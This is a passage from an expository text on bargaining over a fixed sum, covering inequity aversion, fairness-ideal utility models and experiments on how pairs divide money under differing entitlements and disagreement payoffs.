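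2. Each player makes the demand with the highest expected utility given those chances.
3. After seeing the other's demand, each player adds a little to its weight, and the next round begins.

Once a pair reaches one of the three equilibria, it stays there. A pair that divided equally from the first round would earn 250 units each. The simulations gave the following averages:

| Pair | Runs ending in equal division | Rounds to reach an equilibrium | Total earned over 50 rounds |
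|---|---|---|---|
| Two self-interested players | 82% | 6.1 | 228 each |
| One of each | 90% | 4.9 | 223 for the self-interested player, 236 for the inequity-averse one |
| Two inequity-averse players | 95% | 2.8 | 234 each |

The inequity-averse player does better in a mixed pair because he or she is less willing to accept the smaller share. Suppose a player is sure the other will ask for either 5 or 7.5. A self-interested player asks for 2.5 once the chance of facing 7.5 is above 50%, but an inequity-averse player does so only above 71%. Inequity aversion also makes a player less willing to ask for 7.5, but the effect is much smaller. If the other will ask for either 2.5 or 5, an inequity-averse player asks for 7.5 when the chance of facing 2.5 is above 73%, compared with 67% for a self-interested player. As a result, the inequity-averse player got the larger share in 7% of mixed pairs,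 and the self-interested player got it in only 2%.

Two inequity-averse players do better than two self-interested ones because each asks for half under most expectations about the other's demand, so they usually coordinate within a few rounds. Self-interested players react more to their starting expectations and waste more of the early rounds on demands that total more than the dollar or leave part of it unclaimed.

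Torsell then lets the types compete in a large population where players who earn more leave more offspring or imitators. Against a self-interested player, the inequity-averse type earns 236 and the self-interested type earns 228. Against an inequity-averse player, they earn 234 and 223. Because the inequity-averse type earns more in both cases, it takes over from any starting share above zero. In simulations with populations of 200, it took over in 990 of 1,000 runs. Even when 20 or fewer of the 200 players started out inequity-averse, it took over in 77 of 87 runs.

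Players with a stronger aversion do even better. At the highest strength Torsell tried, players lose one unit of utility for each unit of difference. These players earned at least as much as any other type against every opponent, and when two of them played each other, each earned the full 250.

The advantage depends on how unequal the alternatives are. When players could ask for 4, 5 or 6 units, both types earned 222 against a self-interested opponent, and they earned 222 and 223 against an inequity-averse one. The advantage also depends on the random starting expectations. If people already expect others to ask for half, as most of the students in Van Huyck and colleagues' first two sessions seem to have done, both types ask for half from the start and earn the same.

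The learners also cannot plan ahead. A self-interested player who planned ahead might keep asking for 7.5 until a mildly inequity-averse opponent gave in. Torsell adds that the population contains only two types and plays only one game. A dislike of inequality that helps players in this game could hurt them in others, so the simulations show that such a preference can spread but not how common to expect it to be. Torsell also reports that when Kim and Lee (2023) modeled a related game without this kind of learning, inequity aversion spread if players knew each other's type, but not reliably if they were unsure of it.

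### The dispute over the evidence

How much envy and guilt do people actually have? Fehr and Schmidt's 1999 article offered a rough answer, drawn mainly from ultimatum games. It divided people into four groups:

| Share of people | Envy (α) | Guilt (β) |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 30% | 1 | 0.6 |
| 10% | 4 | 0.6 |

Fehr and Schmidt then used these numbers to account for behavior in other experiments. They wanted a single explanation for why people act selfishly in some games and fairly in others. The economist Avner Shaked objected to this procedure, first alone and then with Ken Binmore.

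Shaked (2006), in *On the Explanatory Value of Inequity Aversion Theory*, argues that the theory can fit almost any result because it doesn't specify the distribution of α and β in the population. A population with little inequity aversion behaves selfishly, and one with a lot behaves cooperatively. The theory explains an experiment only if something other than that experiment determines the distribution.

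According to Shaked, the ultimatum game could not do this. About 40% of proposers offered half, which under the theory shows only that their β is at least 0.5. Fehr and Schmidt chose 0.6. Among the experiments they wanted to explain was a public good game, in which people contribute to a shared fund and can then pay to punish others. Their result for that game required some people to have a β of at least 0.6. It also required the same people to have both high envy and high guilt. The ultimatum data could not establish this because they did not include each person's behavior in both roles.

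Shaked also objects that Fehr and Schmidt later changed the numbers. In three papers on employment and other contracts, they assumed that 60% of people are self-interested and 40% have α = 2 and β = 0.6. Binmore and Shaked (2010), in *Experimental economics*, used the research on inequity aversion as a case study in how experimental economists should tighten their standards.

Fehr and Schmidt (2009) reply in *On Inequity Aversion* that they never claimed to have found the only possible distribution. They had picked one consistent with the ultimatum data and called the comparison with other games a crude first test. They later changed the distribution because games with several stages and hidden information are very tedious to solve with four types of people, and they kept the new one fixed across all three contract papers. Those papers used the theory to interpret results, not to test it.

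They also point out that some of their predictions hold for any distribution. For instance, if several proposers compete to make an offer to one responder, the responder gets everything, however much the players dislike inequality. Shaked accepts this result but replies that the game's rules give people little opportunity to act on that dislike.

Binmore and Shaked prefer to explain behavior by social norms that people bring into the laboratory and keep following there if the norms are close to a Nash equilibrium. Fehr and Schmidt object that this explanation is even more flexible, since nothing determines which norm a given experiment will trigger. The objection is especially strong in Divide-the-Dollar, where every exact split is an equilibrium for self-interested players, so a norm could support any of them. Inequity aversion at least excludes some splits once α is fixed.

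In *Blaming the Messenger*, Eckel and Gintis (2009) call Binmore and Shaked's criticism of the theory deeply flawed. Binmore and Shaked write in a rejoinder, which has the same title as their original article, that neither Eckel and Gintis nor Fehr and Schmidt had disputed any of their factual claims. They do not deny that people have social preferences, but they argue that the data do not support the claims made for this particular preference.

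For Divide-the-Dollar, much of the argument is beside the point. The value of β and its link to α do not affect which splits are equilibria. The distribution of α does matter, because it determines how many people would rather break a deal than accept the smaller share. Fehr and Schmidt's two distributions give quite different answers:

| Split | Would refuse the smaller share (1999 distribution) | Would refuse it (later distribution) |
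|---|---|---|
| 65:35 | 10% | 40% |
| 70:30 | 40% | 40% |
| 80:20 | 70% | 40% |

The formula therefore firmly predicts the order in which splits should disappear, but it predicts much less firmly how often people will reject any particular split. An experimenter who chose the distribution after seeing the results could fit either column.

More recent experiments avoid part of this problem. *Guilt and Fairness* (Stringhi, 2026) tests whether behavior changes in the direction inequity aversion predicts. In a trust game, one player decides whether to rely on another, who then decides whether to share. When Stringhi doubled the first player's initial allocation, the share of second players who chose to share fell from 44% to 20%, which is consistent with a dislike of having less than the other player.

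In their reply, Fehr and Schmidt called for statistical methods that sort people into a few types by their choices. Van Leeuwen and Alger (2023) did this in *Estimating Social Preferences and Kantian Morality in Strategic Interactions* and found two or three types. Every type combined a universalization preference with a dislike of being ahead, behind or both.

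## Two players with different ideas of a fair share

In the earlier cases nobody had earned the dollar, so neither player had a better claim to it. People often bargain over money they helped to earn, and then an equal split is only one of several divisions they might consider fair. If the shares that two players consider fair add up to more than a dollar, caring about fairness makes a deal harder to reach, and sometimes impossible.

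Suppose two people make goods and sell them for a dollar in total. Player 1 makes four items, which sell for 6.25 cents each. Player 2 makes one, which sells for 75 cents. Neither had any control over the prices. They might appeal to any of these principles:

| Principle | Player 1's fair share | Player 2's fair share |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50 cents | 50 cents |
| Shares in proportion to the number of items made | 80 cents | 20 cents |
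| Each keeps what his or her items sold for | 25 cents | 75 cents |

The proportions come from *Fairness motivation in bargaining* (Birkeland and Tungodden, 2014), in which two executives divide a bonus. One executive's results depend on the price of oil and the other's on the price of aluminium. Player 1 can argue that only output should count because prices are a matter of luck, while Player 2 can argue that people should keep what their work brings in. If each adopts the principle that gives them the larger share, Player 1 claims 80 cents of the dollar and Player 2 claims 75.

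### A utility with a fairness ideal

In Birkeland and Tungodden's model, each player has a fairness ideal (a share s of the dollar) and a weight β on fairness. (This β is separate from the guilt parameter in the formula for inequity aversion.) Applied to Divide-the-Dollar, a player who asks for x has this utility:

u = x − β(x − s)² if the demands fit

u = 0 if they do not

Because the formula squares the distance from the ideal, small departures hardly matter and large ones matter a great deal.

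Two numbers determine how the player behaves. The first is the most he or she would ever ask for. An extra cent stops being worth having when the added discomfort, 2β(x − s), equals the money gained, which happens at:

x = s + 1/(2β)

The second is the least the player would accept. Setting the utility to zero and solving for x gives:

x = (1 + 2βs − √(1 + 4βs)) / (2β)

An exact split is an equilibrium if each player's share lies between the minimum and the maximum. A player with less than the minimum would rather break the deal, and a player with more than the maximum would rather ask for less.

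Suppose both players have s = 0.5 and β = 5. Each would accept as little as 27 cents, but neither wants more than 60. The only exact splits that are equilibria are therefore those from 40:60 to 60:40. At 70:30, for example, the player who gets 70 cents has a utility of 70 − 20 = 50 cents. Asking for 60 would raise it to 60 − 5 = 55, even though nobody would get the other ten cents.

A guilty player in Fehr and Schmidt's model would never make that change. It happens here because each player compares his or her own share with an ideal and ignores what the other gets, so leaving money unclaimed relieves the discomfort as much as giving it away would. Few people would probably feel that much relief from wasting ten cents. Birkeland and Tungodden avoid this problem because they do not model simultaneous demands. They ask only which divisions both players prefer to no deal, and every split from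 27:73 to 73:27 meets that test.

If the players share an unequal ideal, the equal split can stop being an equilibrium. Suppose both think that people should keep what their items sold for, with s = 0.25 for player 1, s = 0.75 for player 2, and β = 8 for both. Player 1 wants no more than 31 cents and player 2 no more than 81, so player 1 gets between 19 and 31 cents in equilibrium. By contrast, the equal split is always an equilibrium with self-interest, universalization or inequity aversion.

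### Ideals that add up to more than a dollar

If both players think they deserve 70 cents and β = 5, each needs slightly more than 41 cents to accept a deal, so they can still agree on any whole-cent split from 42:58 to 58:42. An equal split gives each player 20 cents less than their ideal, which lowers their utility by 20 cents, from 50 to 30.

At β = 20, the same shortfall reduces each player's utility by 80 cents, more than the 50 cents they would receive. Each player now insists on at least 54 cents, and no division gives both of them that much, so every equilibrium ends without a deal. For example, if both ask for 70 cents, neither would lower their demand to 30 cents to reach a deal. Envy can also lead two players to demand too much, but it always leaves some splits that both would accept.

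When two players have the same ideal and the same β, the equal split is the last to become unacceptable. It does so when β exceeds 1/(2(s − ½)²):

| Share each player considers fair | No split is acceptable to both above β = |
|---|---|
| 55 cents | 200 |
| 60 cents | 50 |
| 70 cents | 12.5 |
| 75 cents | 8 |
| 80 cents | 5.6 |
| The whole dollar | 2 |

Birkeland and Tungodden prove a general version of this result. If the players' ideal shares add up to more than the total, every division leaves at least one player below their ideal by at least half the excess. When the weight on fairness, β, is large enough, that player would rather get nothing than accept, so the players can't agree. If the ideals add up to exactly the total, the players can always agree, and as β rises the acceptable divisions narrow toward the one both consider fair.

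To estimate how strong these feelings are in practice, Birkeland and Tungodden convert estimates from earlier studies of a three-round bargaining game and a dictator game, and get average weights of 6.0 and 7.7. They conclude that realistic players could fail to agree. In the example with 80 and 75 cents, players with a weight of 7.7 cannot agree, because their minimums are about 54 and 50 cents. At 6.0, the minimums are 51 and 47 cents, which leaves about two cents of room for a deal. The estimates are therefore close to the point where agreement becomes impossible, but only for players whose ideals conflict this much.

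A player with a strong conviction about fairness can get a larger share against an opponent who has none. Suppose player 1 has s = 0.7 and player 2 cares only about money. Nash's bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of their utilities, gives player 1 about 57 cents at β = 1, 63 at β = 5 and 67 at β = 20. So each player would benefit from feeling more strongly than the other, but if both have s = 0.7 and β above 12.5, both get nothing.

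These breakdowns depend on the assumption that a failed deal has a utility of zero. Birkeland and Tungodden justify it by supposing that people whose talks collapse carry on as if they had never met, but they admit that the assumption is open to dispute. Someone who believes that 70 cents is rightfully theirs might feel just as wronged by getting nothing from a failed deal as by agreeing to take nothing. The utility of failure would then be −βs², and any positive share would be better, however large β is. The model therefore predicts disagreement only for people who would rather get nothing from a failed deal than agree to an unfair division.

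### Winners and losers of a quiz

Gächter and Riedl (2003), in *Moral Property Rights in Bargaining with Infeasible Claims*, created conflicting claims in a Vienna laboratory. They paired 90 students and asked each pair to imagine heading two departments of a firm. The students took a general knowledge quiz. The better performer in each pair earned a salary claim of 1,660 points and the other a claim of 830. A roll of dice then determined whether the firm could pay both claims. In 11 cases out of 12, it had only 2,050 points instead of the 2,490 needed, and the two students had to agree on how to divide them.

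They had 15 minutes to exchange offers and messages by computer. If they failed to agree, both got nothing from the bargaining, so winning the quiz gave a student no extra power. Before they started, each student privately stated what a neutral arbitrator would consider a fair division.

Winners thought on average that they should get 64% of the money, and losers thought that winners should get 61.6%. The most common answer was two thirds, in proportion to the original claims. The difference is surprisingly small, because people often adjust their idea of fairness to suit themselves. Most of these losers accepted that they deserved less than half, and some even argued for it in their messages.

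The deals gave winners 60.5% on average, and only 11% of them were equal splits. In similar experiments in which nobody had earned a claim, almost everyone divided equally. Winners who thought they deserved more tended to get more.

Seven of the 44 pairs (16%) who bargained for real money failed to agree. The students' ideals conflicted in about half of all pairs. Such pairs took 737 seconds on average to reach a deal, when they reached one, compared with 435 for the others. They also made smaller and later concessions. However, Gächter and Riedl could not show that conflicting ideals directly caused the failures. The gap between winners' and losers' ideals averaged 4.8% of the money in pairs that failed and 2% in pairs that agreed, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

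Gaps this small cannot make agreement impossible in Birkeland and Tungodden's model. If two players share a gap of five cents equally, each falls 2.5 cents short of the ideal and, at β = 8, loses half a cent of utility. These pairs probably had many divisions that both would have accepted, and failed to settle on one before time ran out. Opening offers support this explanation, since they were 28 percentage points apart in pairs that failed to agree and 14 points apart in pairs that agreed.

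Knowing who performed better seems to make players' claims conflict. Karagözoğlu and Riedl (2015), in *Performance Information, Production Uncertainty, and Subjective Entitlements in Bargaining*, had pairs produce the money jointly and told only some pairs who had performed better. Pairs without this information had mostly compatible ideas of a fair share and usually split the money equally. Informed pairs developed strong, incompatible ideas of a fair share, bargained for longer and agreed on unequal divisions. According to Colzani and Santos-Pinto (2021), in *Does Overconfidence Lead to Bargaining Failures?*, every pair in that experiment still reached a deal.

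Colzani and Santos-Pinto tested whether people would fail to agree more often if they overrated their own contribution. At the University of Lausanne, they gave 94 students an easy quiz and 96 a hard one. People tend to think they have outperformed others at an easy task, because they forget that everyone else found it easy too. Each pair then had ten minutes to divide either 39 or 20 Swiss francs, depending on their combined performance. The partners knew which of them had done better, but not by how much.

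| Quiz and amount to divide | Pairs | Sum of the two ideals, as a share of the money | Pairs that failed to agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, 20 francs | 25 | 1.15 | 28% |
| Easy, 39 francs | 22 | 1.16 | 0% |
| Hard, 20 francs | 20 | 1.06 | 5% |
| Hard, 39 francs | 28 | 1.09 | 4% |

Overall, 15% of pairs failed to agree after the easy quiz and 4% after the hard one. This fits the idea that conflicting ideals prevent agreement, although the evidence for a difference is weak (p = 0.076 in a one-sided test). The first two rows are harder to reconcile with that idea, because the students' ideals conflicted equally in both, yet more than a quarter of the pairs with 20 francs failed to agree and none of the pairs with 39 did.

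One possible explanation is that people were less willing to sacrifice a larger sum for a principle. In the model, this would mean a lower β when there is more money. But β would have to be about 78 before two players who each claimed 58% had no acceptable split. The amount of money was also not randomly assigned in this comparison. Pairs got 20 francs because they had done badly on the quiz, and after the easy quiz these students overrated themselves more than the others did. They may have been more stubborn for reasons unrelated to the amount.

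Failures of this size are not unusual. Juan-Bartroli and Karagözoğlu report that between 3% and 31% of pairs fail to agree in experiments that let people bargain freely and ask them what they consider fair.

### What people call fair and what they ask for

Luhan, Poulsen and Roos (2019), in *Money or morality*, tested whether people act on the principles they profess. They recruited 72 students in Bochum, Germany, and began by asking them to divide money fairly between two imaginary people who had earned it through effort, talent and luck. The students did not yet know that they would face the same problem themselves. From their answers, the researchers assigned each student the closest of four ideals:

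| Ideal | What people should keep for themselves | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | Nothing; they should share everything equally | 0% |
| Choice egalitarian | What they earn through effort | 26% |
| Meritocratic | What they earn through effort and talent | 44% |
| Libertarian | Everything they earn, even by luck | 29% |

The students then earned money by solving brainteasers, counting digits on a screen and winning a coin toss. In each of five rounds they met a new partner, pooled their earnings and had five minutes to divide them.

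In 131 cases, a student's professed ideal called for a different opening offer than the most profitable of the four ideals did. Only 18% of these offers followed the professed ideal, while 51% followed the most profitable one. Students who had earned more than their partners made the most profitable offer 92% of the time and followed their own ideal 3% of the time. Those who had earned less were more restrained. They asked on average for about three quarters of their own earnings and a quarter of their partner's, although they could have invoked equality and asked for half of everything.

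When the researchers questioned the students again after the bargaining, fewer than half still had the same fairness ideal. The share of libertarians had risen from 29% to 44%, and seven of the 72 students had become egalitarians.

### Can a fairness ideal explain anything?

A researcher who may choose each player's s after seeing the result can make the model fit almost any outcome. An 83:17 split is an equilibrium, whatever β is, if one player thought 83 cents was fair and the other thought 17 was. The researcher can explain a failed deal by assuming that both players felt strongly entitled to 90 cents. Shaked made a similar complaint about inequity aversion, but in that model the players share the ideal of equality, so only the strength of their feelings is adjustable.

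Luhan and colleagues added fairness ideals to Nash's bargaining solution and tried two ways of choosing them. With the ideals that students had professed beforehand, the model accounted for 94.5% of the variation in the final deals. With ideals inferred from the students' offers, it accounted for 96.2%, but this method is risky because it uses part of the bargaining to predict the outcome.

According to the estimates, people find a deal acceptable only if they get about 99% of their inferred ideal. If two students have earned 20 and 10 euros, their inferred ideals are 20 and about 12.70, so they would need more than 32 euros to reach a deal acceptable to both, but they have only 30. The formula still predicts that they will divide the money roughly 18.60 to 11.40, a split that neither should accept according to the same estimates. A good fit is therefore weak evidence that the model correctly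 describes why people agree.

Researchers can answer the objection by asking people for their ideals before they bargain, so that the predictions can be proved wrong. The predictions did fairly well in Gächter and Riedl's main experiment, where a winner's stated ideal helped to predict that winner's share. But those students already knew whether they had won the quiz when they were asked, so their answers may have reflected what they hoped to get.

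Gächter and Riedl therefore asked another 22 pairs the same question before the quiz, when nobody could know which answer would be profitable. On average, these students thought winners should get about 62%, and winners did get 62% on average. But a student's answer no longer predicted that student's offers, concessions or final share. Ideals stated in advance seem to be a better guide to a group's norm than to who will hold out for more.

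*Sharing with the Powerless Third* (Schwaninger, 2021) adds another safeguard by checking how many hypothetical results a model could fit before fitting it to real ones. In that experiment, two people bargained over money that they could also share with a third, who had no say. Of three models of inequality aversion, the least restrictive was the one where each further step away from equality hurts more than the last. Birkeland and Tungodden's squared term has the same property, so their formula may be flexible even when s is fixed.

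Juan-Bartroli and Karagözoğlu propose removing the choice of s by defining the ideal as the demand that would pay best if both players made it. In Divide-the-Dollar that is always half, so only β is left to adjust. They describe a universalization preference as a fairness preference of this kind, but the two preferences predict different splits. With s = 0.5 and β = 5, 60:40 is an equilibrium and 75:25 is not. With a degree of morality of κ = 0.25, the reverse is true.

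The proposal works less well when people have earned the money. An ideal of half cannot explain why quiz winners got 60% in Vienna, or why so many losers thought the winners should get that much. And if both players think half is fair, their ideal shares add up to exactly one dollar, so the kind of disagreement that Birkeland and Tungodden set out to explain cannot arise.

Players could instead universalize a principle, such as "keep what your items sold for." As with rules based on roles, this test doesn't determine which of the three principles to follow, but it does count against following whichever one favors oneself. If both sellers in the example did that, they would demand 80 and 75 cents, and both would get nothing.

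## Experiments with a real sum to divide

When two people in the same position split a dollar equally, the result reveals little about why they did so. Experiments with unequal positions are more informative because focal points, inequity aversion, universalization, and caution about the other player's demand then predict different divisions. It also matters whether people make simultaneous demands (as in Divide-the-Dollar), exchange offers, or discuss the split.

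### Thirty pairs at a table

An early experiment comes from Nydegger and Owen (1974), in *Two-person bargaining*. They recruited 60 male students and seated them in pairs across a table, where they could say whatever they liked. If two students agreed on a division, the experimenter paid them accordingly. If they did not, they got nothing beyond the dollar each had received for coming. Ten pairs bargained under each of three sets of rules:

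| What the pair divided | Nash's solution | What all ten pairs chose |
|---|---|---|
| A dollar | 50 cents each | 50 cents each |
| A dollar, of which player 1 could get at most 60 cents | 50 cents each | 50 cents each |
| 60 chips, worth 2 cents each to player 1 and 1 cent each to player 2 | 30 chips each, worth 60 and 30 cents | 20 and 40 chips, worth 40 cents each |

The 60-cent cap on player 1's share tested an alternative to Nash's solution, by Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky, in which players' gains are proportional to the most each could get. Those maximums were 60 cents and a dollar, so player 1 should get 37.5 cents and player 2 should get 62.5, but no pair chose this split.

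The result with the chips is the most revealing, because caution among self-interested players predicts the wrong division. The product of the players' gains, which Nash's solution maximizes, is largest at 30 chips each, whatever a chip is worth to either player. Nash's argument from uncertainty about the limit therefore leads self-interested players to that division. Risk dominance also favors it, because the product of the players' losses from switching alone is larger there. At 30 chips each, the players would lose 20 and 30 cents by switching alone to the division of 20 and 40 chips, for a product of 600. At 20 and 40 chips, they would lose 40 and 10 cents by switching alone to 30 each, for a product of 400. These players also had little need for caution, since they could ask each other what they wanted.

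Universalization fits the result only if "the same" means the same amount of money. Each player can get at most 40 cents if they receive equal amounts of money, or 30 chips if they receive equal numbers of chips. If they reasoned as though they did not yet know their roles, they would do best to give every chip to player 1. That would pay 120 cents in total, an average of 60 per player, compared with the 40 each actually got.

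Inequity aversion explains why equal money was attractive, but not why all ten pairs chose it. At a split of 30 chips each, player 1 loses 2 cents by handing over a chip and narrows the earnings gap by 3 cents, so guilt alone would lead player 1 to equalize the money only if β were above ⅔. Player 2 would prefer no deal to 30 chips only if α were above 1. In Fehr and Schmidt's 1999 distribution, nobody has that much guilt and only 10% have that much envy. Differences in preferences should have produced some variety in the deals.

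Nydegger and Owen suggest instead that people in an unfamiliar situation fall back on a shared norm, and that equity is one of the strongest. The equity norm also makes equal money payoffs a natural focal point. Sitting face to face may have strengthened the norm.

### What the players know about each other's prizes

Roth and Malouf (1982), in *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining*, removed face-to-face contact. Their players could exchange typed messages from separate computer terminals but did not know whom they were bargaining with. A monitor stopped any message that revealed a player's identity.

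In their first experiment, from 1979, pairs divided 100 lottery tickets. Each ticket gave its holder a 1% chance of winning a personal prize, which in one game was $1.25 for player 1 and $3.75 for player 2. An equal division of tickets would give each player a 50% chance of winning. For their average winnings to be equal, player 1 would need 75 tickets and player 2 would need 25.

When both players knew both prizes, player 1 got about 35 more tickets than player 2 on average, a division of roughly 67:33. When each knew only their own prize, the average difference was less than three tickets.

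People with limited information may be following Nash's solution, which gives each player 50 tickets, or they may be dividing equally whatever both can see. Roth and Malouf designed a second experiment, with chips, to distinguish between these explanations.

In some of its games, each chip player 2 received left two fewer for player 1. Player 1 could get at most 150 chips and player 2 at most 75. Nash's solution gives them 75 and 37.5 chips, while an equal division gives them 50 each. In the two versions where players knew only what their own chips were worth, player 1 got an average of only 7 more chips than player 2 in one and 4 more in the other, compared with the 37.5 that Nash's solution predicts.

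This counts against explanations based on self-interest and uncertainty, which lead to Nash's solution. It also poses a problem for inequity aversion as economists usually define it. Players who don't know what the other's chips are worth can't tell who is ahead in money, so they have no clear reason to insist on equal numbers of chips. A focal point fits the result better, because both players can see the chips and each knows that the other can. Universalization also fits, if players imagine each other asking for the same number of chips.

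When players knew all the values, they had two focal points, equal chips and equal money. With chips worth 1 cent to one player and 3 cents to the other, 37 of the 41 deals that used every chip were at one of these splits or between them, and the average was roughly halfway. Anonymous players who typed to each other therefore disagreed about which kind of equality mattered, while Nydegger and Owen's players, who talked in person, all chose equal money.

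### Demands without talk

The equal split also survives when people cannot communicate. *From ultimatum to Nash bargaining* (Fischer, Güth and colleagues, 2006) reports a Berlin experiment in which 60 students played 60 rounds with changing partners. The first player demanded a share of 100 units. The computer showed this demand to the second player with a probability that both players knew. A second player who saw the demand could accept or reject what was left. Otherwise, the second player had to name a demand too, and the rules of Divide-the-Dollar applied.

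The table shows what happened in the rounds closest to and furthest from simultaneous demands.

| Chance that the second player sees the first demand | First player's average demand | Second player's average demand when unable to see the first | Share of these unseen demands that broke the deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50.3 | 49.5 | 7% |
| 90% | 58.6 | 44.9 | 43% |

A second player who cannot see the first demand faces the same rules in both rows, so only the expectations differ. In the second row, the first player probably expected to make a take-it-or-leave-it demand and so had reason to ask for more. Second players seem to have anticipated this, since they asked for less.

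Half was still the most common demand for both players in every version, but the averages changed, so not everyone was asking for half on principle. Some players evidently ask for half because they expect the other player to do the same, which is consistent with a focal point or caution. A weak moral preference could also contribute, since a player with one would accept somewhat less than half.

### Unequal disagreement payoffs

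In real bargaining, people often have something to fall back on if they fail to agree, such as another job offer. Suppose player 1's disagreement payoff, d1, is 40 cents instead of zero, and player 2's, d2, is 10 cents.

If the players care only about money and make simultaneous demands, any exact split that gives each player at least their disagreement payoff is an equilibrium. Player 1 can therefore get anything from 40 to 90 cents, including an equal share.

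To get a single answer, economists usually assume that the players divide the gain from agreeing. Without a deal the players have 50 cents between them, and with one they have a dollar, so the gain is 50 cents. If each gets half of it, player 1 ends up with 40 + 25 = 65 cents and player 2 with 10 + 25 = 35. In general, player 1's share is:

x1 = d1 + ½(1 − d1 − d2) = ½(1 + d1 − d2)

The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions both give an equal split for self-interested players who value every cent equally. So does risk dominance in the game with simultaneous demands.

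The formula also predicts that player 1's share will rise by 5 cents if player 1's disagreement payoff rises by 10 cents, and fall by 5 cents if player 2's rises by 10 cents. Adding the sizes of these two effects and dividing by 10 gives a responsiveness of 1. If player 1 got half regardless of the disagreement payoffs, responsiveness would be 0.

### How fully people use a stronger position

Anbarci and Feltovich (2017), in *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?*, measured this responsiveness with 176 participants at the University of Aberdeen. In each bargaining round, two people had £10 to divide. They first spent five minutes using a key to turn strings of letters into numbers, and each string they completed added 15p to their own disagreement payoff. One person got shorter strings and so usually had the stronger bargaining position. Each person then saw both disagreement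 payoffs.

Some participants each made a single demand at the same time as their partner. Others had two minutes to bargain freely by exchanging offers, and either partner could accept the other's offer. Nobody could send messages.

In about a quarter of pairs, the stronger player had a disagreement payoff of more than £5, so an equal split would leave that player with less money than no deal. The table gives the estimated responsiveness, which is 1 under the standard prediction.

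| | Simultaneous demands | Exchange of offers |
|---|---|---|
| Equal split costs neither player money | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| Equal split costs the stronger player money | 0.70 | 0.82 |

Suppose the disagreement payoffs are 40 and 10 cents, players with equal disagreement payoffs split equally, and the two effects are the same size. A responsiveness of 0.27 then gives a split of about 54:46, and 0.67 gives about 60:40, while the standard prediction is 65:35. The data are consistent with full responsiveness only in the bottom right cell.

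When an equal split cost neither player money, 54% of the agreements reached by simultaneous demands were equal splits, as were 42% of those reached by exchanging offers. When an equal split cost the stronger player money, these figures fell to 5% and 8%. Overall, people who exchanged offers reached agreement in 80% of cases, compared with 62% for those who made simultaneous demands.

Having worked for their positions seems to have had little effect on how much participants used them. When Anbarci and Feltovich assigned disagreement payoffs at random in an earlier experiment, responsiveness was about 0.4 with simultaneous demands and 0.6 with free bargaining.

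### Why they hold back

The difference between the two columns is hard to explain by preferences alone, because the participants came from the same pool and presumably disliked inequality to the same degree. But people who exchange offers can ask for 65, see the reaction and try again, while someone who makes a single demand has to guess.

Caution is not a complete explanation either. Suppose the players with disagreement payoffs of 40 and 10 cents are considering only 65:35 and 50:50. Player 1 does better on average by asking for 65 if the chance that player 2 asks for 35 is above 40%. Player 2 does better on average by asking for 35 if the chance that player 1 asks for 65 is above 37.5%. If each player thinks the other's two demands are equally likely, they will therefore reach 65:35. Risk dominance also favors this split, because the product of the two players' losses from switching alone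 is 15 × 25 = 375 at 65:35 and 10 × 15 = 150 at 50:50.

These players are cautious, so they ask for half only if they already expect the other player to do so. A focal point can create that expectation. Caution and a focal point together also explain the rows of the table, since half is a much less obvious choice when it would leave one player worse off than no deal. Anbarci and Feltovich take no position on whether focal points or fairness preferences are responsible.

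Inequity aversion can explain much of the difference between the rows too. Suppose both players have α = 0.5 and β = 0.25. Their utility without a deal is no longer just their disagreement payoff, because that outcome is unequal too. With disagreement payoffs of 40 and 10 cents, the gap is 30, so player 1's utility is 40 − 0.25 × 30 = 32.5 and player 2's is 10 − 0.5 × 30 = −5. If player 1 gets x cents, where x is at least 50, the product of their gains in utility is:

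(0.5x − 7.5) × (155 − 2x)

This falls as x rises above 50, so Nash's solution is an equal split. If player 1's disagreement payoff is 60 instead, the same calculation gives player 1 about 64 cents, compared with a standard prediction of 75. Moderate inequity aversion therefore predicts that a small advantage in disagreement payoffs leaves the split equal, and that a large one shifts it less than the standard model predicts.

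A universalization preference gives a similar pattern. If the disagreement payoff is 40 cents, a player who imagines both asking for 65 expects to get 40, which is less than the 50 they would get if both asked for half. If the disagreement payoff is 60 cents, they would expect to get 60 instead, so asking for half has no moral advantage and the preference no longer supports the equal split.

These results rule out the possibility that people care only about money and always divide the gain equally, which would make all four numbers 1, and the possibility that they demand half regardless of the circumstances, which would make all four 0. The results do not distinguish the effect of focal points from that of moderate fairness preferences, although the effect of exchanging offers suggests that expectations matter as well as preferences.

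### Giving up money to be equal

People who can talk while bargaining sometimes agree on equality even when it costs one of them money. In *On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining*, Navarro and Veszteg (2020) had 210 participants in Paris and Tokyo bargain anonymously for five minutes by exchanging offers and typed messages. Each pair divided 150 virtual hens, whose eggs they sold for real money. The eggs per hen, the taxes and the number of hens each player would keep without a deal varied by round.

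In one round, every hen laid one egg, and the players would keep 90 and 30 hens if they failed to agree. An equal split would give each player 75 hens, 15 fewer than the stronger player would keep without a deal. About 21% of deals left one player worse off than no deal would have. In another round, the stronger player's hens laid twice as many eggs as the other's, so the two would earn 180 and 30 units of money without a deal, while equal earnings would give them 100 each. In that round, 52% of deals left one player worse off than no deal would have.

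Self-interest, even combined with caution, cannot explain such deals, because a player who was sure of getting 180 had no need to accept 100. A focal point alone cannot explain them either, unless people are willing to give up money to reach it.

Guilt can make the stronger player prefer equal earnings to no deal. In the second example, that player is 150 units ahead without a deal and has a utility of 180 − 150β. Equal earnings give a utility of 100, so the player prefers them if β is above 0.53, as it is for 40% of people in Fehr and Schmidt's 1999 distribution.

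In a third round, equality cost the stronger player more. Without a deal, the stronger player would again have 180 and the other player 30, but because of taxes, equal earnings would give them only about 69 each. To accept that, the stronger player would need a β of about 0.74, which is higher than anyone's in that distribution, and equal deals were in fact rare. Navarro and Veszteg report that people often accepted equality when it cost the stronger player up to 44% of the disagreement payoff, but seldom when it cost 62% or more.

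The calculation shows only that guilty players might prefer equality to no deal. It does not explain why they failed to get something better, since the stronger player would gain from many other divisions. In 64% of the pairs that failed to agree, the weaker player refused to take less than the other, even though some of these offers would have paid more than no deal. Envy or a strong belief in equality can explain that refusal, but pure self-interest cannot.

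Equal splits at a cost to one player were much rarer in Aberdeen, where nobody could send messages. The lack of talk may not be the reason, because the experiments also differed in other ways, including whether participants worked for their disagreement payoffs. Anbarci and Feltovich point out that talk could make splits more equal, by making bargainers feel closer to each other, or less equal, by helping the stronger one argue for a larger share.

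### Equality against total earnings

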